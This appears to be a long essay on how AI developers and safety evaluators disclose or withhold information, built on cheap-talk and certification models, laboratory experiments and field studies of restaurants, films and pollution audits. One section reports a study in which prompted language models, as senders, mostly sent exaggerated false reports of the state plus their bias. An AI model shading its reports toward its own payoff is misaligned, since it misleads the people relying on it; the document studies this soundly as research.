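Suppose a lie is worth 5 to a developer now, and the evaluator's trust is worth 1 to it in each later dealing. If the evaluator discovers a lie, it never believes the developer again. Let δ be the weight the developer gives to the next dealing relative to the present one, g the gain from a lie, r the value of trust per dealing and p the chance of discovery. Honesty pays if

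g ≤ p × r × δ/(1 − δ)

If the evaluator discovers every lie, δ must be at least 5/6. If it discovers only half of them, δ must be at least 10/11. A developer will have a lower δ if it may go bankrupt or be bought before its next model, or if it expects a single launch to decide the competition.

The condition has to hold for the largest temptation to lie, not the average one. *Cheap Talk Reputation and Coordination of Differentiated Experts* studies customers who deal repeatedly with specialists such as mechanics and physicians. It finds that full honesty may break down if some problems are much more profitable to treat than others, and that the highest sustainable level of honesty falls as the number of specialists grows, probably because each then has less future business to lose.

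The evaluator's threat to ignore a developer forever also has a weakness, because carrying it out would deprive the evaluator of information. The evaluator may therefore be tempted to forgive the developer after a scandal, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to fear the threat.

### Credibility that a sender can spend

The evaluator may not know what the developer wants. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies how a sender whose motives are unclear to the receiver builds trust through accurate reports, and when the sender benefits from exploiting that trust to mislead the receiver.

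In an invented example with two dealings, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer is a friend who always tells the truth, and a 20% chance that it is an enemy who gains whatever the evaluator loses. In each dealing the AI model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the evaluator learns afterwards which it was. The evaluator estimates the probability of danger, and its loss is the squared error multiplied by the stakes, which are 1 in the first dealing and 10 in the second.

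An enemy lies in the second dealing, where the stakes are 10. The evaluator allows for this by giving only 80% credence to what it hears, so the lie is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 to the enemy. If the enemy had also lied in the first dealing, the evaluator would ignore its second report and keep its credence at 50%, and the second dealing would be worth only 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. Adding the 1 gained from the first lie gives a total of 3.5. The enemy therefore tells the truth in the first dealing, when the stakes are low, and lies in the second, when they are high. If the stakes were 10 and then 1, it would lie immediately.

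When the receiver is uncertain about the sender's motives, even a sender with strictly opposed interests reports accurately for a while. A long record of accurate reports on minor matters is therefore weak evidence of what a developer will report when it has much more to gain from lying.

A good reputation is also an imperfect substitute for commitment. *Trust and betrayals* (Pei, 2021) models a patient player who wants the trust of a series of short-sighted partners and can always gain by betraying them. Even in the player's best equilibrium, they get less than they would if they could commit in advance.

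### An honest adviser that fears looking biased

Concern for reputation can also make an honest sender lie. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser that wants exactly what the decision maker wants, but that the decision maker suspects of bias in a known direction. The model also fits an evaluator reporting to the public. Suppose the public thinks there is an even chance that the industry has captured the evaluator, and that a captured evaluator always wants the public to believe that models are safe. Suppose also that an honest evaluator's private judgment is right three times in four.

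If honest evaluators report truthfully and captured ones always say "safe", the public will update its opinion of the evaluator as follows:

| Report | What turns out to be true | Chance that the evaluator is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | Safe | 43% |
| "Safe" | Dangerous | 20% |
| "Dangerous" | Either | 100% |

Saying "safe" lowers the evaluator's standing from 50% to 43% even when the model turns out to be safe. An honest evaluator that cares only about good decisions still minds this, because the public will give its advice less weight next time. With these numbers and the same squared losses as before, it truthfully reports that a model is safe only if the next decision matters less than about 12 times as much as the present one.

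Beyond that point, honest evaluators sometimes call a model dangerous when they believe it is safe. "Dangerous" then means less, so using it falsely does less harm, while calling a model "safe" looks even more suspicious. Morris proves that if evaluators care enough about later decisions, the process ends in babbling. Caring more about later decisions made the developer in the previous examples more honest, but it can destroy the credibility of an initially honest evaluator.

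The result holds only if the evaluator's judgment is fallible and impossible to verify. If the evaluator could later prove what it had found, concern for its reputation would keep it honest. The public must also suspect a bias in one direction. If people think an evaluator is as likely to be an alarmist as an industry ally, and there are only two possible verdicts, honest reporting is an equilibrium again. With a finer scale of verdicts, Morris expects reports to cluster in the middle. If the bad adviser is an enemy of the kind Sobel assumed, telling the truth never damages an honest adviser's reputation.

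In Morris's model, the public can still benefit from judging its advisers. Captured evaluators may shade their reports less to protect their reputations, and the public may learn which evaluators are captured. Either benefit can outweigh the distortion of honest advice. *Good Lies* (2019) goes further and argues that some lying can be useful. If most of the experts who misreport are biased, their lies reveal their bias, and a decision maker who cares enough about later choices may do better than if every expert had told the truth.

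### Certifiers that charge a fee

A certifier examines a product and reports on it to buyers, as a rating agency does for bonds. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) asked how much a certifier would reveal if it had no competitors and could choose its fee and disclosure rule in advance.

Suppose a model's value to the public is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each developer receives what the public believes its model is worth. Only the certifier can prove a model's value. If it charges a fee c and reports the exact value of every model it certifies, the fee works like the cost of publishing in the earlier model, and developers whose models are worth less than 2c don't seek certification. The certifier earns an average of c(1 − 2c) per developer, which reaches its maximum of 0.125 when the fee is 0.25.

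The certifier can earn four times as much by revealing nothing about quality. It issues the same certificate to every developer who pays, and the public assumes that any model without one is worthless. A certified model is worth 0.5 on average, so the certifier can charge just under 0.5. Every developer pays, and the certifier takes nearly all of the value. If some models would do more harm than good, the certifier rejects those, because excluding them raises the price it can charge. The certificate then reveals only that a model meets a minimum standard.

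This extreme result depends on a monopoly certifier and a public that assumes the worst about uncertified models. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition creates its own problem if developers can choose which report to show.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that raters are honest but imprecise, and that investors don't account for issuers choosing which ratings to publish. Suppose a model's true grade is 3, and each evaluator is equally likely to give it 2, 3 or 4. If the developer gets two independent reports and publishes the better one, the published grade averages 3.44, even though both evaluators reported honestly. With three reports it averages 3.67. If the evaluators' errors were a tenth as large, the inflation would be a tenth as large, so ratings shopping inflates grades most where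 products are hard to assess. A public that knew how many reports the developer had ordered could correct for the inflation.

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012), the raters themselves can inflate ratings. A rater weighs the fee for a flattering report against the risk to its future business. Suppose the fee is 3, the developer will not pay for an unfavorable report, and a false report has a 40% chance of exposure. A monopolist with future business worth 10 expects to lose 4 by inflating, which is more than the fee, so it stays honest. If two raters split that business equally, each expects to lose only 2, and both inflate. Inflation is also more likely when more investors take ratings at face value, because flattering reports then sell for more.

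A certifier that gives in to pressure too often eventually becomes useless to the developer as well. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2020) observe that an institution can persuade people only if it can deliver bad news, which may mean resisting pressure from its superiors. In the earlier example, the public trusted a pass only if the test passed no more than about 26% of unsafe models. If pressure leads an evaluator to pass a larger share, the public approves no models.

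### Dependence on access without a fee

A small example shows how dependence on access can bias even an unpaid evaluator. The evaluator wants only to prevent harm, and every new model has a flaw that would cause 10 units of it. A blunt report prevents all 10 units, and a softened report prevents 6. After a blunt report, there is a 20% chance that the developer ends the evaluator's access for good, leaving it unable to prevent any further harm. Access always continues after a softened report.

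If the evaluator gives each later model 0.9 times the weight of the one before, softening every report prevents 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 units of harm, while reporting bluntly prevents 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 36. The evaluator therefore softens its reports out of concern for the public. If it cares more about later models, a smaller risk of losing access is enough to make it soften them.

| Weight on the next model | Softening is better if the risk of losing access exceeds |
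|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 7% |
| 0.95 | 4% |

The evaluators that care most about long-term results are the easiest to influence, and the developer doesn't need to threaten them explicitly. In this example, the evaluator is right to soften its reports because blunt ones could lose it access. If its access were guaranteed, it could report bluntly every time and prevent 100 units of harm instead of 60.

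Softened reports may prevent less than the example assumes, because readers can't distinguish a serious flaw described gently from a minor flaw described accurately. If readers knew exactly how much the evaluator softened its language, they could correct for it, but the developer would then have the same reason to punish a softened report as a blunt one. The risk of losing access also grows if the developer can easily replace the evaluator with a more accommodating one, because it can then look for a favorable evaluator without paying any of them.

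## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

The models described so far assume that senders lie whenever lying benefits them, and that receivers know this and allow for it. In laboratory experiments, senders don't reliably lie when it would benefit them, and receivers don't reliably allow for lies. An experimenter recruits volunteers, usually students, and pays them according to how well they do as sender or receiver. This lets the experimenter set the bias exactly and compare every message with the truth, which nobody can do with a real company.

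### Messages that nobody can check

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the first direct test of the Crawford–Sobel model. Four senders and four receivers were paired at random over twelve rounds. The state was a whole number from 1 to 4, and the receiver chose a number from the same range. As the bias grew, messages became less informative and receivers matched the state less often, though the drop in matches was weak except between widely different biases. According to Blume, Lai and Lim's survey of communication experiments, several equilibria fitted the results at a low bias and none did at higher ones.

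This game was too small to separate the equilibria well. A receiver who learns nothing is indifferent between 2 and 3, and if she breaks the tie by following the sender, half of her choices look like full trust. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, avoided the problem with five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and nine actions (1 to 9). Their three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 players, mostly undergraduates at UCLA, and no two players met more than once. If the state was s and the receiver chose a, the payoffs in points were:

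- receiver: 110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4
- sender: 110 − 10 × |s + d − a|^1.4

Here d is the bias, measured on the scale from 1 to 9. Both players knew d and the payoffs. The table gives correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Each cell lists the correlation in the most informative equilibrium first and the experimental result second.

| Bias d | State and message | Message and action | State and action |
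|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

Messages carried less information as the bias, d, grew, as theory predicts. But at every bias except the smallest, messages were more informative than any equilibrium allows. Receivers also relied on them more, though at d = 1.2 this difference was not statistically significant. At d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. Yet when senders sent the message 5, the state was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. A receiver who knew how senders behaved would have chosen about 3.

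Actual receivers used this information badly. At d = 4 they earned 65.8 points per round, but would have earned about 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium, because receivers erred further toward trust than senders did toward honesty. Practice made no clear difference, even in a session with 31 rounds at this bias.

In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) also found that Taiwanese subjects conveyed more information than equilibrium predicts, although behavior came closer to equilibrium when the number of states was cut from five to three. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarizes 25 years of such experiments. Senders reliably convey less information as the bias grows, but there is little or no sign of the intervals that theory predicts. Senders mostly add some amount to the true value.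 A receiver who learns how much they usually add can subtract it and know more than in any equilibrium.

Receivers often don't discount exaggerated claims enough. Blume and colleagues describe a market game by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which sellers could make any claim about an asset's quality. In theory nobody should have traded, because buyers had good reason to assume the quality was low. More trades went through when sellers could make claims than when they couldn't, mainly because buyers believed inflated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth.

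### Strictly opposed interests

When interests are strictly opposed, talk should be worthless on average. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009), in *Enjoy the Silence*, tested this with 240 undergraduates at Maastricht University, half of whom played the basic game. A computer picked one of two payoff tables and showed it only to the sender, who then told the receiver, truthfully or not, which table it was. If the receiver chose the right action, the receiver got 5 points and the sender got 1. A wrong choice reversed the payoffs. In equilibrium, half of all messages are lies and receivers trust half of the messages. Senders could also pay a small fee to say nothing, which a selfish sender would never do.

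With a fee of 0.1 points, 51.7% of messages were true, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. With a fee of 0.5, 53.9% were true. Receivers trusted 55.3% and 56.6% of messages, respectively. Even with the higher fee's rates, a receiver whose trust was unrelated to the truth would choose correctly only 50.5% of the time and average 3.02 points, compared with 3 without messages. The theory therefore predicts receivers' gains almost exactly, even though it is slightly wrong about how people behave here.

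About 10% of the time, senders paid to stay silent. Those who did so more often were more truthful when they spoke, so some may have been paying to avoid choosing between lying and losing.

A larger difference between the payoffs for winning and losing may remove the excess honesty. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2004), in *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, used the same kind of game but without the option to stay silent. Senders told the truth significantly more than half the time when the payoffs were 2 and 1, but not when they were 9 and 1.

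The other half of the Maastricht students played a version in which the receiver learned the outcome and could then cut both payoffs to zero. Receivers who had trusted a lie punished the sender this way in 42% to 47% of cases, depending on the fee for silence. Receivers who had distrusted a true message also ended up with one point, but they punished in only 4% to 18% of cases. The lie itself evidently bothered receivers enough that some gave up money to punish the sender.

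The threat of punishment raised the share of true messages to between 57% and 65%, and trust to between 72% and 77%. It also roughly doubled the rate of silence, to about 20%. With the low fee, senders earned an average of 2.64 points by staying silent and 2.28 by lying. Telling the truth earned them 1.73, because receivers usually believed it. Silence was also the weak point in the model of penalties for false statements.

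Much of the honesty came from the people who punished. In *Truth, trust, and sanctions*, Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl (2011) had 160 students play for the same payoffs with and without punishment, and classed 53 of them as punishers. When nobody could punish, the punishers told the truth 64% of the time and the others 49%. When the students could later choose which version to play, the punishers chose the one with punishment about half the time, although it paid 19% less. The others chose it 20% of the time.

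Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2017), in *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game*, found that severe sanctions that cost the enforcer nothing substantially reduced deception.

### Conscience or limited reasoning

Senders may reveal more than standard game theory predicts because they think lying is wrong and will give up some money to avoid it. The other explanation is that they reason only a step or two ahead about what the other side will do.

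Gneezy's 2005 experiment is the best-known evidence that people have a moral aversion to lying. According to Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, its main result is that people lie more when they gain more from it, and less when it does the receiver more harm. *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) reports that Gneezy's subjects passed up some gains when getting them required a lie, even though the consequences for both sides were the same as when no lie was needed.

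Other experiments have no receiver. Subjects see a private result and report it to the experimenter, who pays them according to the report. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined a meta-analysis of earlier studies with new experiments of this kind. Lafky and colleagues summarize the results as fitting a mixture of wanting to be honest and wanting to look honest.

The rival explanation is that the excess information comes from players who stop reasoning early, not from players who mind lying. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes her. A sender who expects to be believed reports the number she wants the receiver to choose, which is the state plus the bias. A more careful receiver subtracts the bias, so a more careful sender adds it twice. Cai and Wang could classify about 75% of their players as one of these types. With d = 4, a sender who adds the bias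 twice reports 9, the highest possible message, in every state, and 9 was by far the most common message.

Measuring the body's reactions has not settled the question. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. Blume and colleagues note that the widening could be a sign of guilt or of mental effort.

Lafky and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. If conscience is responsible, people who are honest with the experimenter should also be honest with a receiver. If limited reasoning is responsible, true messages should be the ones that pay best, given what senders expect receivers to do. Each subject therefore played both kinds of game. In the games with a receiver, subjects worked in teams of two and exchanged opinions on how to play, which showed what they expected. These were the payoffs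 in one of those games, with the sender's first:

| State | Receiver chooses X | Receiver chooses Y | Receiver chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 80, 80 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |
| Green | 30, 10 | 10, 80 | 50, 50 |

The sender could say that the color was blue, that it was green, or that it was either blue or green. In equilibrium, the messages convey no information and the receiver always chooses Z.

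If a completely selfish sender expects the receiver to take every message at face value, she says "blue" when the color is blue and gets 80. When it is green, she does best if the receiver chooses Z, so she says that it could be either. Both statements are true, and each reveals the color, because she says "either" only when she has seen green. A receiver who thought one step further would realize this and respond to "either" by choosing Y.

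The results mostly favored limited reasoning as an explanation. In the vast majority of cases where senders were truthful toward receivers, truthfulness was the best response to what they expected. Honesty with the experimenter did not predict honesty with a receiver well. Lafky and colleagues also told senders whether the current round would count toward the receiver's pay, and found no evidence that concern for the receiver affected their messages.

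In an experiment described by Blume and colleagues, Wood found evidence of both motives but gave more weight to limited reasoning. Some truthful messages are attempts to deceive. Sutter found that a significant share of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to believe it.

Conscience is harder to rule out as an explanation in the constant-sum game, because the people who told the truth most often also gave up money to punish lies. Perhaps a minority of people dislike lying, while much of the excess information in other games comes from senders and receivers misjudging each other.

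Receivers' trust depends partly on how they see the situation. In *Truth and Trust in Communication*, experimenters put people in a cooperative or a competitive context, then had them play a game like Gneezy's. Receivers trusted the advice less in the competitive context, although the advisers were just as truthful. Calling the relationship between developers and evaluators adversarial might similarly make evaluators more careful without making developers less honest.

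### Too much trust in silence

Unraveling requires receivers to treat silence as bad news. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether they do. The sender can show or hide a number from 1 to 5, and the receiver has to guess it, so the game closely resembles the earlier example with five safety grades.

Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about the hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted what receivers would do, so they hid bad news because they expected it to work. Unraveling has also stayed incomplete when receivers could consult other people and when experimenters described the task in terms of hygiene ratings.

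Vague statements can work in the same way. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which a leader knew whether the state of a joint project was low, intermediate or high. In the intermediate state it was efficient for both players to contribute, but the follower would not do so if he knew the state. When leaders could send only precise messages, they often lied and called an intermediate state high. When they could also send vague messages, they used those instead. Leaders in the other two states spoke precisely, so followers could have inferred the intermediate state from a vague message, but they did not.

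The public is probably more like the receivers who got no feedback. It seldom finds out what a silent AI developer was hiding, so it has little chance to learn how suspicious to be. A professional evaluator sees more cases and can ask the developer whether it ran a particular test.

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) describes an experiment in which a sender's message had two parts and only one could be verified. Receivers' earnings did not differ significantly between when they chose which part to verify and when senders chose. An evaluator with time for only one check might therefore lose little by letting the developer choose it, as long as the check is accurate. But a developer that can also choose how lenient the check is could make it useless.

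### Commitment, rival experts and public statements

In theory, a sender that always wants approval reveals nothing when its messages cannot be verified (cheap talk), everything when they can, and something in between when it can commit to a test. The ability to commit should therefore lead it to reveal more when messages are unverifiable and less when they are verifiable.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2017) tested both predictions by varying the chance that a sender could revise its message after learning the state. They report that the amount of information senders conveyed changed in the predicted direction in both cases. Senders also gave more information to receivers who demanded more before acting, just as a developer facing a stricter public would choose a stricter test. But senders revealed more than the theory predicts when information was verifiable and less when it wasn't, so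 verifiable evidence helped receivers more than predicted.

Experiments have also tested some of the models with several parties, and Blume and colleagues review the results. Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's model of two audiences. Speaking in public made senders truthful in the cases where the model predicts it, including the one where neither audience could have believed them in private. In the case called subversion, adding a second audience disrupted communication that had worked with the first alone. Players were again more honest and more trusting than predicted, but in this experiment they moved closer to the predictions with practice.

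Battaglini's method for questioning two experts works well only when the questions are simple. In Vespa and Wilson's experiment, two senders advised a receiver about a state with two parts. The method worked reasonably well when each sender shared the receiver's interests on one part, but when they shared interests on a combination of the two, the senders exaggerated in their own favor. In the earlier example with two kinds of safeguards, the developer had to report on only one kind and would probably answer honestly, but the biosecurity firm had to report on a combination and might not.

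Restricting what senders may report can help. In an experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, many more players followed the method when each sender could report only on the part where its interests agreed with the receiver's. An evaluator might similarly use a form that asks each expert a narrow question and has no space for general advice.

Minozzi and Woon had two senders with secret biases report on a single scale. Receivers did well by averaging the two messages. But the senders exaggerated more and more over the 24 or 32 rounds, and communication gradually broke down.

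### Language models as senders

AI systems have also played the sender. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, June 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B on the Crawford–Sobel game with states between 0 and 1. Each prompt gave the model the state, its bias b and the payoff rules, and asked for one short message to the receiver. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third stressed accuracy and honesty. The test used five levels of bias and 200 states for each combination of model, prompt version and bias, for a total of 12,000 messages.

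The table shows how much information the messages carried, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to reveal which twentieth of the range the state is in).

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 2.7 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 3.8 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 4.2 |

Like people, the models gave less information as the bias grew, but always more than in equilibrium. They usually reported a number close to the state plus the bias, instead of naming a range. With a bias of b = 0.08, for example, the line that best fits the reports is 0.077 + 0.968 × the state.

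A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it from the report and recover the state almost exactly. Even a receiver that believes the inflated report does better than in equilibrium. If the bias b is 0.12 and the report is too high by that amount, this receiver's squared loss is 0.0144, compared with 0.035 in the most informative equilibrium.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models in this task are not exploiting the incentive to mislead. That seems too generous. Although the messages were informative, most were false, and reporting the state plus the bias is exactly what a selfish sender would do if it expected the receiver to believe the message.

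This may also be why the prompt made little difference. The amount of information differed by less than 0.04 between the payoff and honesty prompts, and which prompts produced more depended on how the researchers measured it. A model that already acts as if it will be believed cannot gain by being vaguer when told to maximize its payoff. The measure of information also ignores any constant exaggeration, so it cannot show whether the models exaggerated less when told to be honest.

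The size of the effect depends on how the receiver interprets the messages. The main receiver was a statistical model fitted to each language model's own messages at the same bias, so it had learned that sender's habits. It recovered an average of 0.86 across the positive biases. A simpler version that used only the stated number recovered 0.70, still more than twice the equilibrium average of 0.32. Two versions that analyzed the text without reading numbers recovered 0.30 and 0.24. These low scores are weak evidence that the models revealed too little, because almost all the messages contained a number and these versions could not interpret a message such as "0.0592".

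The researchers had planned to rely mainly on a different measure, the number of intervals into which the messages divided the states. This number was about two at every bias, even with no bias, when the models reported the state exactly. The measure therefore failed to detect even complete honesty, and the main finding rests on a measure they had intended as secondary.

Not all the models understood the game. When asked what the receiver and the sender each wanted, Claude answered correctly in 15 of 15 cases, GPT-4o in 13, Gemini in 10 and Llama in only 1. Leaving Llama out hardly changes the results.

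All four models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. The payoff was also only a sentence in the prompt, so the models had nothing at stake. A system trained on actual rewards might learn to be more strategic. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned the game by reinforcement, adjusting their behavior according to the payoffs they received. These agents' messages also tended to become less informative as the bias grew.

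### From the laboratory to organizations

The amount of excess honesty is one of the results least likely to apply to AI developers, because students in the constant-sum experiments earned roughly 10 euros for an hour and a developer deciding what to disclose has far more at stake. Gneezy's subjects lied more when they gained more, and senders in the constant-sum game no longer showed significant excess honesty when winning paid nine times as much as losing.

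An organization can also reason more carefully than a student, because it has weeks to prepare a statement and lawyers to consider how each sentence will be read. If limited reasoning explains most of the excess information that students reveal, a developer will probably reveal less. Hsieh and Wang's result supports this prediction, since players came closer to equilibrium when the game was simpler. But Lafky and colleagues found that teams of two also revealed too much, so working together doesn't guarantee careful reasoning.

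Conscience may work differently in a company, where several people handle the same report. Suppose that a third of employees would refuse to take part in a false statement. If the statement needs approval from three employees chosen at random, it goes through about 30% of the time. If managers can choose the three, it always goes through. The same employees could therefore block most false statements or none, depending on how the approvers are chosen.

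The direction of these effects is more likely to apply to AI developers than their size. In several games and with different groups of subjects, senders convey less information as their interests diverge from the receivers', and verifiable evidence makes communication more informative. These results follow from incentives that companies also face. The experiments may understate the difficulty for receivers, who usually know the sender's bias and often learn the truth after each round, while the public knows neither for certain when it reads a developer's safety claims.

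Experiments with prompted models reveal little about how the companies behind them communicate, because a company's motives come from revenue, competition and its employees' careers. Such experiments are more relevant if a developer uses a model to draft its safety reports. An evaluator could then ask the same model to draft a report from test results whose meaning the evaluator already knows, and measure how far the draft departs from those results.

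## Field evidence from other industries

Food manufacturers, restaurants and film studios know things about their products that buyers would like to know, and researchers can compare what these companies published with what they withheld. The evidence on evaluators comes mainly from factories and bond issuers that choose and pay the people who evaluate them.

### Which companies disclose

Food manufacturers in the United States could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required them on most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used label information and supermarket scanner data to compare the salad dressing market before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the fattier dressings didn't. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat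 content.

Unraveling therefore started but stopped early. The usual explanations for nondisclosure don't fit well here, because labels were cheap and credible, and shoppers had no reason to doubt that a manufacturer knew what was in its own dressing.

Maricopa County, Arizona, adopted voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often. But among those with an A, the cleanest posted less often than the rest, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. Customers who took every missing grade as a bad sign would have misjudged some of the cleanest restaurants.

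Film studios usually show new films to critics before release, but sometimes withhold them. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them, and critics later gave these an average score of 30 out of 100, with none reaching 67. Studios would withhold only the very worst films if moviegoers reasoned as the theory assumes, but would profit from withholding every below-average film if moviegoers drew no conclusion from missing reviews. Studios' actual behavior was much closer to the first case.

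### Whether silence pays

Withholding a film from critics seems to have been profitable. Brown and colleagues found that withheld films earned about 23% more on their opening weekend than reviewed films, after allowing for differences in quality ratings, budget, advertising, number of theaters, the fame of the actors and other factors. There should have been no difference if moviegoers had correctly inferred the quality of unreviewed films.

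Studios choose which films to withhold, and they may pick films that would have sold well anyway, such as a bad film with an excellent trailer. Brown and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching withheld films to reviewed ones that had seemed about equally likely to be withheld, and the premium rose to between 35% and 55%. But matching can only account for recorded characteristics. In the companion paper *To Review or Not to Review*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) put the premium at 10% to 30% and acknowledged that selection may explain part of it.

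Other evidence makes the trailer explanation less likely. Viewers rated withheld films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than reviewed films of comparable quality, which suggests that they had expected something better. An earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review*, based on 856 films, found that withheld films earned no premium in foreign markets or DVD sales. Reviews were usually available by the time films reached those markets, but a good trailer should still have helped.

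The premium also grew over time. From 2000 to 2005, studios withheld about 6% of films, and the opening-weekend premium was 6%, too small to distinguish from zero. From 2006 to 2009, they withheld about 18%, and the premium was 35%. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned how little moviegoers read into missing reviews, and did so faster than moviegoers learned to be suspicious. If that is right, AI developers that now publish unfavorable safety results may publish fewer of them once they see that omissions go unpunished.

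The salad dressings with the most fat lost significant sales after a national law required them to carry labels. Shoppers had apparently underestimated how much fat they contained. This evidence compares one market before and after the law, so growing worry about fat, or publicity for the new labels, could explain part of the decline. Either would probably have hurt sales of the fattiest dressings most.

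Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County is a better test of what a business gains by staying silent. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded by issuing grade cards from January 1998, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Cities in the county could decide when to make display compulsory, so for some months some restaurants had to show their cards while others could choose. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection results with quarterly sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants.

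Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% for those with a C. Inspectors came at random times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that already had cards with similar ones still waiting for an inspection.

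Where display was voluntary, restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and those with a B or C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie think news coverage had led customers to believe that every restaurant with a card had to show it, so they took a missing card to mean that the inspector hadn't come yet. As in Dye's model, restaurants hiding a bad result could pass for restaurants that had no result.

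### What compulsory grades changed

Compulsory display raised hygiene scores by an average of 4.4 points and voluntary display by 3.25. Jin and Leslie don't treat this small difference as strong evidence for or against unraveling, in which restaurants disclose without being forced to once they have a standard way of doing it, because restaurants in the voluntary areas could expect display to become compulsory soon. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in cities that had adopted the rule.

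It is also unclear how much of the rise in scores reflected cleaner kitchens. All restaurants in the county began receiving cards at their next inspection, which left no comparison group for the scores, and the county revised its scoring criteria two months after the cards began. Inspectors also seem to have become more lenient once a low score could hurt a restaurant's business, even though they worked for the government and took no fee from restaurants. Scores were spread smoothly before the cards, but afterwards a large number fell at exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

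Jin and Leslie looked for independent evidence in hospital records and estimated that compulsory cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. This became the study's best-known result, and officials and commentators often cited it in later debates about restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the longer record did not support the estimate. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the cards were introduced, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. Applying the original method to neighboring counties that did not change their restaurant grading also produces the same "effect".

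In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They reported a pronounced decline relative to central and northern California but an insignificant one relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties. The outbreak seems the more likely explanation, since the decline began several years before the cards were introduced. Ho and colleagues did not reexamine the findings on scores and revenue.

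Restaurant grade cards may still have prevented some illness. In a working-paper version of their study, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions for food poisoning, so a short study can easily find an effect that isn't there, while more careful methods can miss a substantial one. This problem would be worse for AI disasters, which are presumably rarer than food poisoning. Researchers may have to judge AI disclosure rules by their effect on developers' conduct, because disaster counts will be weak evidence of whether the rules work.

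### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

The best evidence on paid evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

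The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. Auditors could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

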